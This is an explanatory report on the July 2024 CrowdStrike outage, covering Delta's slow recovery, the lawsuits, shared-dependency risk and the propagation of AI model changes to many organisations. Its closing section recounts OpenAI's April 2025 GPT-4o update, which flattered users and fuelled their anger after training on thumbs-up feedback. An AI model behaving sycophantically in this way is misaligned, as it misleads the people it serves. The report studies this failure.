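The software tracks where pilots and flight attendants are and which flights they can work, and it was still working through a backlog of changes from the shutdown. Meanwhile, the halt in flying had left crews in the wrong cities. One or two crew members would reach a gate and wait for the others until they hit the legal limit on their working hours, and Delta would have to cancel the flight. That left the crew and the aircraft in the wrong place for the next day's flights, which then needed changes too, so each day's cancellations helped cause the next day's. On Monday 22 July, three days after CrowdStrike corrected the file, Delta cancelled more than 1,200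 flights.

Other airlines received the same file as Delta and did much better. American Airlines had largely recovered by Friday evening. United took about three days to recover and cancelled some 1,500 flights, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta cancelled about 7,000, and Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* also reports more than 10,000 delays. The disruption affected 1.3 million customers.

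Delta said it took longer to recover because the faulty file hit it harder and left it with more to repair. It said that 60% of its most important systems, including the backups, ran on Windows, and that its staff had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand. Bastian argued that Delta relied more heavily than its competitors on both CrowdStrike and Microsoft. On this account, the crew software failed because the outage had left it with incomplete data.

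CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's technology. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that both companies call the airline's systems outdated and say it turned down offers of help. Delta replied that the offers came too late to be useful. Fortune (2024) quotes a letter from CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, who objected to a "misleading narrative that CrowdStrike is responsible for Delta's IT decisions". Carlinsky also asked why other airlines had recovered so much faster.

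Neither account conflicts with the basic facts. The 40,000 servers are a good explanation for the severe disruption on Friday and perhaps for the weekend's problems. They explain the following week less well, because by then, according to Delta itself, the main obstacle was crew software that was running but could not keep up. Southwest Airlines had a similar scheduling collapse in December 2022, which suggests that airline crew systems can fail this way after any large enough shock. But Delta's crew software had been coping until CrowdStrike's file brought down the systems around it.

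If Delta could have recovered as well as United did, its slower recovery caused about 5,500 of its 7,000 cancellations. That comparison is unfair to Delta if United had far fewer crashed servers. Even so, the gap between the airlines is too large to ignore when using Delta's losses to measure the update's harm. CrowdStrike caused the outage, but the harm also depended on how well each customer had prepared for one.

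### Who paid

CrowdStrike's standard terms limit its liability to the fees the customer has paid, in effect a refund, though large customers may have negotiated better terms. Such limits are common for software, and they keep prices down, because a supplier that had to cover every customer's lost business would charge for the risk. But they also mean that the amount a supplier owes after a failure has very little to do with the damage. In Delta's case, Carlinsky put CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million, or about 2% of the airline's estimated loss.

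Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. On the same day, CrowdStrike filed its own case in federal court, asking the court to confirm that the contract limited what it owed. Delta's claims include computer trespass and gross negligence, meaning carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. The gross negligence claim matters because courts often refuse to enforce a liability limit when a supplier was that careless.

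In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed Delta's fraud claims about statements made before June 2022, but allowed its claims of gross negligence and trespass and a narrower fraud claim to go ahead. News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue "much of its lawsuit", while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reported that the bulk of it had been dismissed. The ruling looks better for Delta than the number of surviving claims suggests, because gross negligence is its most likely way around the liability limit. Carlinsky still expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions.

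A ruling at this stage decides only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a case. Ellerbe noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike could have found the error by testing the update on one computer. CrowdStrike's account of the failure makes that hard to dispute, and also supports Delta's complaint that there was no staged rollout. Delta's claim that CrowdStrike released the file without even minimal testing is weaker, because the company did run some checks, however poor. The court has not yet decided whether they were poor enough to count as gross negligence. CrowdStrike wrote in its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the case remained undecided in June.

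CrowdStrike has nonetheless recorded about $196 million in expenses related to the outage, after deducting money due from its insurers. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report filed in March 2026, lists $60 million for the year to January 2025 and $118 million for the year after. The following quarter added $18 million. The total is less than 4% of Parametrix's loss estimate for the largest American companies, and it covers lawyers and other professional services, so it isn't a measure of compensation. CrowdStrike gave customers commercial concessions separately, and describes the settlements it has offered some of them as "immaterial" in amount and fully covered by its insurance.

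Passengers have recovered nothing from CrowdStrike through the courts. A group of them sued for negligence and public nuisance, and a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025. The dismissal rested on the Airline Deregulation Act, not on whether CrowdStrike had been careless. The Act bars state-law claims that relate to airline services, so that airlines don't face different rules in every state. According to CrowdStrike, the court held that the Act applied even though the passengers were suing a software company. The passengers appealed, and the appeal was still pending when CrowdStrike filed its annual report. A separate passenger case against Delta was also unresolved in June 2026.

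Investors did no better. They accused CrowdStrike of misleading them, but a court dismissed their case in January 2026 and they did not appeal.

Passengers could still claim refunds from the airline. On 23 July 2024, the US Transportation Department opened an investigation into Delta's treatment of passengers after what it called a "high volume of consumer complaints". *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike outage* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the department closed the investigation in November 2025 without seeking a penalty, though the decision became public only on 15 June 2026. The department found that Delta had given prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage and disabilities, and told the airline to notify passengers in good time of their right to a refund.

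That finding deserves some weight, but not much. Under President Trump, the department has been reversing airline penalties from the Biden years, and it waived $11 million that Southwest owed over its 2022 collapse. Shepardson describes the Delta decision against that background. The department was also looking at how Delta treated stranded passengers, so its decision does not settle whether Delta or CrowdStrike was to blame for stranding them.

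If Parametrix is right about insurance, the largest American companies bore $4.3 billion to $4.9 billion of their losses themselves, unless they could recover some of it from suppliers. Even an insured company may have to fight for payment. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that in July 2026 a cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed United nothing for the outage, because third parties had already fully compensated the airline. This is the insurer's argument, not a finding by the court, and it would mean that United's loss had passed to others. If the insurer is wrong, United was still waiting two years after the outage for cover on a loss it says it had insured.

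## Why had no one added up the exposure beforehand?

Fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers crashed on 19 July 2024, yet airlines grounded flights and hospitals went back to paper. Several groups each had part of the information needed to foresee this. CrowdStrike knew who its customers were, the customers knew which of their services needed Windows, and security researchers had been warning about reliance on a single product for two decades. If anyone had combined this information to estimate what a bad Falcon update would do to everyone at once, they had not made the estimate widely known.

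### Which one percent?

Microsoft's percentage gives a family laptop the same weight as a computer that prints boarding passes, but Falcon was rare on family laptops and common on computers of the other kind. According to news reports, CrowdStrike had more than 24,000 customers, including nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2024), its annual report to American regulators, puts the number of customers at 29,000 at the end of January 2024. CrowdStrike and its resellers had sold mainly to large organisations, and 25 of the 50 American states had standardised on its platform.

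The 8.5 million crashes averaged about 290 computers per customer across 29,000 customers, but the distribution was very uneven. Mass General Brigham's 45,000 computers and Delta's 40,000 servers together made up 1% of the worldwide total.

How organisations install security software matters as much as which ones buy it. An intruder needs only one unprotected computer, so a careful company puts the sensor on all of them, including backups. A hospital without Falcon lost none of its own machines, while one with Falcon could lose nearly every Windows machine that was switched on. Almost no organisation had losses close to the average of 1%. If the crashes had struck Windows machines at random, a hospital with 1,000 of them would have lost about ten and carried on.

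### Countries where few organisations ran Falcon

China, Russia and Iran, where CrowdStrike had few or no customers, saw little disruption, which offers a rough comparison. The BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that hardly anyone in China uses CrowdStrike, an American company that has been outspoken about the cyber threat from Beijing. Gao Feng, a Gartner analyst, gave CNBC the same explanation. The release came just after noon in Beijing on a working Friday, so switched-off computers do not explain the light disruption there.

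Feng's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft outage* reports an estimate by the Chinese security company QAX that the update affected "tens of thousands" of installations in mainland China, mostly at foreign firms and their joint ventures. Even 90,000 would be about 1% of the crashes worldwide. QAX competes with CrowdStrike and used the outage to recommend domestic suppliers, but its estimate is consistent with the other reports.

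Reuters' *Sanctioned Russia emerges unscathed in global IT outage* (2024) reported no known CrowdStrike customers in Russia. Iran's National Center for Cyberspace credited sanctions with protecting Iran from the outage, because they had forced the country to develop its own services.

The faulty update could crash only computers running Falcon, so the more useful finding is that so few services in these countries failed indirectly, through a foreign supplier whose computers had crashed. Falcon's absence is only one possible reason. China also depends less on Microsoft, its main cloud companies are domestic, and a local partner runs Microsoft's services there separately from the global ones. Any of these could have kept foreign failures from spreading there.

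The evidence from Iran is the weakest. Friday is the weekly day of rest there, and the release came before eight in the morning, so many office computers were probably off. Goudarzi (2024), in *Global IT chaos*, quotes a researcher who credits Iran's reliance on SCADA, a type of system that controls equipment such as power grids and pipelines. That might explain why the electricity stayed on, but it wouldn't apply to airline check-in, which doesn't use SCADA.

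Indonesia makes a better comparison, because sanctions do not cut it off from American technology. The outage began there late in the morning on a working day, but the country largely avoided disruption. ABC's *China got through the CrowdStrike meltdown virtually unscathed. Here’s why* (2024) quotes an Indonesian security expert, Alfons Tanujaya, as saying that only a few thousand computers in the country ran CrowdStrike and that most airlines and airports did not use it. Two airlines, AirAsia and Citilink, still reportedly had trouble with check-in, possibly because of suppliers elsewhere.

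These countries had avoided one shared dependency, but not necessarily others. Local companies such as Kaspersky dominate the Russian security market, and VTB, the country's second-largest bank, planned to raise the domestic share of its software from 85% to 95% within the year. A faulty Kaspersky update might have disrupted Russia but not the United States. Russian technology expert Eldar Murtazin told Reuters that any software could fail this way without proper checks on new releases.

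### How every risk assessment can be right and the total still missing

Imagine 1,000 organisations, each with a 1% chance of a serious computer outage in any year. Every one of them has assessed its own risk correctly. If the outages are independent, the number of organisations that fail in a year has

$$\text{mean} = np = 10, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 3.$$

Most years have between 7 and 13 outages. The chance of 100 or more in one year is less than one in $10^{64}$.

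Now suppose that every outage comes from one supplier that all 1,000 organisations use. Each organisation still has a 1% chance of an outage each year, and the average is still 10 outages a year. But on average, 99 years in 100 now have no outages, and in the other year all 1,000 organisations fail.

Real dependence lies somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often equipment such as a reactor's pumps will fail, have a simple way to describe it. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, gives the example of two pressure sensors on the same pipe. Each can break down by itself, but solids can also plug the connection they share, or a technician can calibrate both of them wrongly. The beta-factor model divides each component's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent part $\lambda_I$ and a common part $\lambda_c$, and defines

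$$\beta = \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_c.$$

$\beta$ is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the simplest version of the model, a common cause disables every component at once.

If $\beta = 0.1$ for the 1,000 organisations, each one's 1% risk consists of a 0.9% chance of a local outage and a 0.1% chance of an outage that hits everyone. The three cases compare as follows.

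| | Independent | One shared cause | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk for one organisation | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average outages per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A typical year | about 10 | none | about 9 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 99 | 31 |
| Yearly chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% | 0.1% |

In the last column, nine out of ten of a firm's outages are local. The firm could investigate each one thoroughly, find a failed disk or a contractor's mistake, and conclude that its outages have only local causes. In a typical year, the whole group looks almost exactly like 1,000 independent organisations. Yet its standard deviation is ten times as large as theirs, because of an event that almost nobody has seen.

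Pooling everyone's records would not help much. Ten years of data from 1,000 organisations would give 10,000 yearly records, with about 90 local outages. But the common event would have only ten chances to happen, and there is a 99% probability that it never happens. An analyst who estimated $\beta$ from those records would probably get zero.

The same applies to CrowdStrike's record of about 13 years in business without a failure on this scale. Even if the chance of such a failure had been 20% a year, the company would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of going 13 years without one. The record is some evidence about the risk, but much weaker evidence than a customer count in the tens of thousands might suggest.

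*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for banks that share a cloud region, a settlement system or an AI model. In the paper's model, the catastrophic scenario comes from the shared provider, although most recorded incidents happened elsewhere.

The same model measures how much a common cause weakens backups. Suppose a system and its backup are each down 1% of the times they are needed. If they fail independently, both are down one time in 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, both are down about one time in 900. Adding a second backup would reduce the chance that all of them are down to one in a million if failures were independent, but only to about one in 1,000 with $\beta = 0.1$, and even ten backups would leave it there. Zio (2025), in a lecture on the subject, warns that ignoring dependent failures leads to "gross underestimation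 of risk".

The value of $\beta$ for Falcon's customers is unknown, and 0.1 is only an illustration. For industrial safety equipment, Rausand cites a standard that sets $\beta$ with a checklist of about 40 questions, giving 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the units that process their signals. *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for nuclear plants, suggests 0.1 for a first pass, presumably as a cautious value. But engineers try hard to keep safety equipment in a plant separate. $\beta$ could easily be higher for thousands of companies that run identical software and receive an update in the same hour.

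The model is also too crude to forecast well, though it does show how a shared risk can go unnoticed in an ordinary failure record. It assumes that either one component fails or all of them do, but on 19 July a customer could lose only half its computers because the rest were off. Rausand points out that analysts usually hold the total failure rate fixed, so lowering $\beta$ to reflect a new safeguard raises the calculated rate of independent failures. Taken literally, this would mean that a staged rollout at CrowdStrike causes more of its customers' disks to fail.

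### Who held which piece

Engineers distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several failed together. Coupling factors are usually similarities, such as the same software or maintenance procedures. An organisation can look for root causes internally, but to find a coupling factor it has to compare itself with others. A company rarely knows what security software its competitors run, let alone what a nearby hospital runs.

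Customers had the best information about consequences. Delta knew which of its systems ran Windows and Falcon, and could have worked out what would happen if they all stopped. But it knew less about its suppliers' systems. It might have known that an outside company handled its bookings, but not what security software protected that company's servers or those of the company's own suppliers.

Two attacks had recently shown how far such chains extend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending files securely, and reached more than 2,500 organisations and about 90 million people. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processed a large share of American health transactions, halted insurance claims and pharmacy processing across the country for weeks. Both attacks were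 deliberate, so they are weak evidence of how often accidents happen. But as in the outage of 19 July, a fault in one widely used product or company harmed many organisations that depended on it.

The book recommends, as one remedy, a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components inside a program. This would help a company find out whether a product it had bought contained something like MOVEit. It probably would not have revealed the dependence on Falcon, because the sensor was a separate program running on the same computer as the booking system, not a component of it.

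CrowdStrike had the best information about concentration, because it billed the customers and its sensors reported back from their machines. It advertised its Asset Graph product as tracking a customer's devices, users and applications and the relationships among them. But the company would still have struggled to tell from this whether a server held an archive or the only copy of a hospital's operating list for the next morning, or whether staff could manage with paper if the server failed.

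CrowdStrike acknowledged in its annual report that its platform might contain errors "not detected until after deployment", but it described the danger as harm to its own reputation, business and financial results. The risk section of an annual report is written for investors, so this doesn't prove that nobody at the company had thought about harm to others. In the same report, CrowdStrike told investors that its business "is not dependent on any particular end customer". It had checked how much it relied on each customer, but no standard form covered how much its customers collectively relied on it.

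Insurers had a direct financial reason to add up the exposure. Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 organisations in the example, and each outage costs it $1 million. If outages are independent, it expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. With $\beta = 0.1$, it pays about $9 million in nearly every year, but $1 billion in the rare year when all 1,000 have outages together. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) describes this as a threat to the risk pooling that insurance depends on, and cites earlier work on why such events need models that drop the usual assumption of independence.

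Insurers had started to add up this kind of exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper mainly about insuring AI agents, notes that cyber insurers have modelled outages at the largest cloud companies for years. A cloud company is an obvious single point of failure because its customers' systems run on its computers, but Falcon ran on the customers' own computers, which look like separate risks. Even a perfect insurance model would have covered only policyholders' insured losses. Parametrix estimated that these were at most a fifth of the cost to the largest American companies.

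Governments saw the exposure sector by sector. A banking supervisor could ask banks about their suppliers, and an aviation regulator could ask airlines, but neither was responsible for hospitals. Britain had already set up a regime for overseeing critical suppliers to finance because of worry about reliance on a few cloud companies. The American government had a closer view of Falcon, because its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was paying for CrowdStrike's platform to help protect civilian federal departments. The agency would have known how common Falcon was in government, but it would not have had a list of every airline and hospital that used it.

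Nuclear engineers can analyse common causes of failure because one operator owns the plant and has the drawings, but nobody has equivalent drawings for an economy. In *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems*, Ebrahimy (2014) planned to study how computer failures spread through British infrastructure, and expected the computing sector to be hard to view as a whole because it was complex, had many different owners and lacked data.

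The IAEA guidance also treats fully different components as safe from common causes of failure, but tells analysts to check whether they contain identical parts. Analysts would need to do this even with good drawings. For example, a hospital that uses two booking companies, so that one can cover for the other, gains little protection against a bad Falcon update if both companies run Falcon.

Even if somebody had added up every customer's estimate of its own losses, the total would have been too low, because each estimate would probably have assumed that everyone else was still working. A hospital that loses its computers can normally send ambulances elsewhere, and a passenger whose flight is cancelled can often rebook with another airline, but not when the other hospitals and airlines are down too. No customer was in a position to estimate these additional losses.

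### The warning of 2003

The general warnings published in the years just before the outage had a much older predecessor in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which argued that the world had made itself vulnerable by running nearly all its personal computers on Windows. It called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease, and said that "monocultures create aggregated risk like nothing else".

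Much of their argument fits the 2024 outage well. They distinguished redundancy (spare copies of a system) from diversification (different kinds of system), and recommended diversification against flaws that every copy shares. They wrote that their comments would apply to any company as dominant as Microsoft, and that nobody should have to wait for deaths before acting on risks of this size.

But they were worried about attackers rather than faulty updates, and especially about worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable computer to the next. A worm spreads faster when more of the computers around it are vulnerable. Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, written two years later, cites research that found the problem worsened sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the computers in communication with one another. A bad update from a supplier has no such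 threshold, because it goes straight to every subscriber, however few of the surrounding computers run the same product.

As their main remedy, Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. This cap might have limited the damage on 19 July, since the faulty file harmed only Windows machines. But the damage also depended on which computers ran CrowdStrike's security program. A regulator looking for the next dangerous monoculture by market share would have overlooked the program because it was on less than 1% of Windows computers.

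The warning met serious objections at the time. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with a critic at The Register that the real problem was Microsoft's flawed design, which its popularity magnified. On this view, a sound product could be used everywhere without harm. That is true in principle, and CrowdStrike could have avoided the outage with better checks while keeping every customer, but in practice, using one product everywhere means relying on its maker never to make a serious mistake.

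Another objection, from the analyst Michael Gartenberg in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, was that attackers go after whatever is popular, so any system that replaced Windows would attract them instead. Geer had already said that a world running only Linux would be just as bad, which suggests that the two disagreed less than it seemed. Gartenberg's objection is much weaker when the failure is an accident, because programming errors aren't aimed at the most popular product. If ten security companies had divided CrowdStrike's customers among them, there might have been more bad updates, but each would have reached about a tenth as many organisations.

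Little changed after the warning. Geer reported in 2005 that there had been no great rush to diversify, and that the Department of Homeland Security had more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft's software. Microsoft did introduce some variety within Windows. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), it announced that the next version would scramble code so that an attack that worked on one copy might fail on another. This is a good defence against an intruder who needs to know where things are in memory, but it doesn't help when a program tries to read a 21st item from a list of 20, because every copy makes the same error.

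By July 2024 the general danger was well known, and the concentration of CrowdStrike's customers was close to public knowledge. The company advertised how many large firms it served, including most of the Fortune 500. But nobody had published which flights would stop if the software failed on a Friday, or which hospitals would be unable to send their patients elsewhere.

A rough total does not look impossibly hard to estimate. Parametrix published a loss estimate within about a week of the outage, though by then everyone knew what had failed and for how long. But someone could have described the scenario in a sentence beforehand: every Windows computer with Falcon crashes and takes up to several days to repair. An estimate based on that scenario might have been off by a factor of three and still been far more useful than none. The missing information explains why there was no precise total,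 but it does not fully explain why there was no rough one.

### Why nobody was paid to find out

Buyers of security software have good reasons to choose what others have chosen. CrowdStrike told investors about a "powerful network effect", in which data from each customer improves detection for all. If that is even partly true, the largest supplier offers better protection because it is the largest. *How to build a sovereign network?* (2025) describes a similar pattern among telephone and data network operators, which buy from only one or two manufacturers because the equipment works together and bulk orders are cheaper, and so become highly dependent on them.

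Each of these decisions can be sensible for the buyer. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on the use of AI models in British finance, makes the general point that concentration turns "individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability". It adds that a single firm cannot see this kind of dependency from its own position or reduce it through its own controls.

A map of the dependency would have been worth making for organisations as a group, but hardly worth the price to any one of them. Suppose it costs $5 million to produce and would save 1,000 organisations an average of $10,000 each. The total benefit is $10 million, but an organisation that paid for the map alone would spend $5 million to save $10,000. Each organisation would therefore do better to wait for another to pay.

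Even with the map, one customer could do little about the total exposure. It could leave CrowdStrike and protect its own computers from the next bad file, but the other 999 customers would still fail together, and it would still suffer if any of its suppliers were among them.

A company may even lose less when its competitors fail at the same time. If a shop's tills crash while its neighbour's are working, its customers go next door, but if both shops' tills crash, some customers come back the next day. The public is worse off in the second case, because nobody can buy anything, but the first shop loses less business. Its managers also have a better excuse, since they bought the same respected product as everyone else. This excuse has limits, as Delta found when its rivals recovered first, but it weakens the incentive to pay for protection against the failures that do the most harm to everyone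 else.

CrowdStrike was better placed to estimate the exposure than any single customer, but had less reason to publish an estimate. Its standard contract limited what it would owe after a failure, so most of the losses would fall on customers and on people who had never heard of the company. An estimate of how many hospitals its next mistake might disable would also have been awkward to show prospective buyers.

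Secrecy was also legitimate, because a complete list of which organisations use which security product, and for what, would be very useful to attackers. Anyone who compiled one would have had to keep most of it confidential, which would have made it harder to sell and harder for outsiders to check.

Fear of losing a job may have been another deterrent. Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consulting company, when the 2003 warning came out, and lost that job soon afterwards. The digital rights group EDRi attributed the dismissal to the report, and also gave @stake's explanation that Geer had not obtained approval to release a document that opposed the company's views. The two accounts are compatible. One dismissal is weak evidence about an industry, but it can't have encouraged similar warnings from people whose employers depended on a large supplier's goodwill.

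*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues for public supervision of shared suppliers because no single institution that depends on them can remedy the danger they pose. It seems right that individual institutions lack the incentive to act. But supervisors might not have asked about a security sensor either, since cloud companies were the obvious candidates for supervision.

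### What a shared product prevents

The case against concentration omits its benefits to customers. A security company with many customers can pool what it learns from attacks and afford specialists whom a small hospital could never hire. If those customers had each used a weaker product, there might have been no global outage on 19 July, but many more separate break-ins over the preceding years. Few of these would have made international news. Geer, a leading critic of monoculture, accepted that organisations have a real choice between embracing sameness to manage their risks consistently and avoiding it for the sake of survival.

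The earlier example can show what this choice depends on. Suppose 1,000 organisations use separate, weaker products, and each has an independent 2% yearly chance of a serious failure, whether from a break-in or a crash. With a better, shared product, each organisation's chance is 1%, and a tenth of that comes from a common cause that hits all of them at once. Over 1,000 years, the separate products lead to about 20,000 failures. The shared product leads to about 9,000 local failures and, on average, one day when all 1,000 organisations fail together.

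By a simple count, the shared product wins easily. If a failure does $k$ times as much harm when everyone fails together, the two arrangements are equally bad when

$$9{,}000 + 1{,}000k = 20{,}000,$$

which gives $k = 11$. The separate products are better only if the loss of one organisation is more than 11 times as harmful when all the others are down as well. That seems unlikely for shops. For emergency rooms in the same city it might be true, because patients can survive a closed hospital if there is an open one nearby.

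These numbers are invented, and the real ones are not available. It is hard to establish how many break-ins Falcon has prevented, partly because CrowdStrike holds the best data and has an obvious interest in the answer. The value of $k$ is just as uncertain, since even the number of patients harmed on 19 July is unknown. Some break-ins also affect many organisations at once. The attack on Change Healthcare disrupted pharmacies across the United States for weeks, so a security product that stopped one such attack could offset a good deal of trouble elsewhere.

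On the available evidence, the concentration on CrowdStrike may have been reasonable, even counting the outage of 19 July. But the benefits of a shared product don't remove the need to work out what happens when it fails. A hospital that learned its booking supplier ran Falcon, as its own wards did, could have kept the software and printed the next day's appointments every evening.

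## How can a change to an AI model reach many organisations at once?

A hospital can rely on an AI company it has never dealt with, much as some hospitals relied on CrowdStrike only through a booking supplier. Suppose its doctors use a program, bought from a software vendor, that summarises referral letters. The vendor rents a language model through a cloud company such as Amazon, and the model comes from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that checks loan files with another vendor's program may be using the same model, and neither the bank nor the hospital would have much reason to know.

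The faulty Falcon file reached customers through one channel, the content update. An AI provider can change what its customers get in several ways, many of which leave the model's name unchanged.

### From the provider to the hospital

Retraining a model changes its weights, and the provider usually releases the result under a new name. A vendor's program requests a model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version and often include a date, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates between June and November 2026 to `chat-latest`, an alias for the model in use in ChatGPT at the time. A vendor whose program requested `chat-latest` got a different model after each update without changing its code. OpenAI recommends its other model names for products that customers depend on.

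Version pinning, or asking for a fixed version by its full name, protects against this. In January 2026 OpenAI moved the alias for one of its voice models to a December version, but developers who preferred the October version could still ask for it by name. In advice to developers reproduced in *Backward compatibility*, OpenAI warns that the same instructions could work differently in two dated versions of GPT-4o. It recommends pinning a version and testing it regularly.

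But a customer can pin a model only if the provider has released a dated version of it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company put an improved GPT-4o behind an alias on 27 March 2025 and planned to offer a dated version within weeks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that no dated version had appeared more than a year later, and that OpenAI had removed the alias in February 2026. A vendor that had built a product around that version of GPT-4o could not keep using it.

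A provider can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. In its own products, it puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. OpenAI edited these instructions in January 2026 to make ChatGPT more conversational, according to its later release notes. An edit to ChatGPT's system prompt would not normally affect vendors, because they mostly use the programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests directly to the model, and usually write their own instructions.

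Changes to safety filters, which are checks separate from the model that block or divert certain requests, can affect vendors' products. Wu describes how, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. That change applied to OpenAI's own product, but when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to API customers a year later, it added monitoring that can stop a conversation for review if an AI agent seems to be misbehaving. If OpenAI changed what triggers that monitoring, a vendor's product might start to halt on tasks it had completed the day before, even if the vendor had pinned the model version.

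Pinning also gives no protection against changes to the serving system, the computers and programs that run the model. In February 2026 OpenAI changed the programs behind two models to make them run about 40% faster, and told customers that the weights were unchanged. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug in how these models encoded images and advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. A vendor that tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned forms before the fix may have seen worse results than its customers later got under the same model name. A similar change could introduce a bug instead of fixing one.

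Providers can also change the interface's default settings. If a vendor doesn't choose how much the model should reason before it answers, the provider's default applies. OpenAI changed that default from medium in GPT-5 to none in GPT-5.1, so a hospital whose vendor upgraded without choosing a setting would have got answers produced with less reasoning. Providers also withdraw settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its interface returns an error for three settings that control how varied the model's wording is.

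Cloud resellers add their own rules for retiring and upgrading models. Amazon's Bedrock sells access to Claude and, since June 2026, to OpenAI's models. Anthropic warns that Bedrock and one of the two Google services that offer Claude set their own retirement dates for Claude models. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, normally gives 14 days' notice before it retires a model, though it may adjust this to fit the provider's schedule. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft planned to upgrade some customers' GPT-4o installations automatically from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring them. After an automatic upgrade, the customer's product keeps running with a different model producing the answers.

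The vendor chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides what to tell the hospital. It can switch models or pass easier work to a cheaper one. According to InfoQ (2026), users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it handed tasks to a cheaper model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Providers are also taking over some of the vendor's work. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering healthcare configurations, which combine a model with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. An edit to that index could change the answers at every clinic whose vendor uses it, even if the model stayed the same.

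A doctor who uses a vendor's AI summary tool sees the summary and perhaps the vendor's logo, but not which model produced it. Pinning the model version fixes the weights but little else, and the vendor usually decides whether to pin. The hospital would have to ask the vendor which model the tool uses and whether its version is pinned.

### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by the end of Friday everyone had it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

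OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The result depends on the weight given to each signal. OpenAI had prepared several changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each looked like an improvement when tested separately. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

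OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not shown how much each change contributed.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people using the new version with those of people using the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mainly worried about its tone and style. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers'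 concerns.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It measured approval, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model with the same kind of clicks. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well on the test. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar weakness, because they used the same wildcard that kept the defect hidden.

Complaints began almost immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted within about a day of the release that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours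 because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

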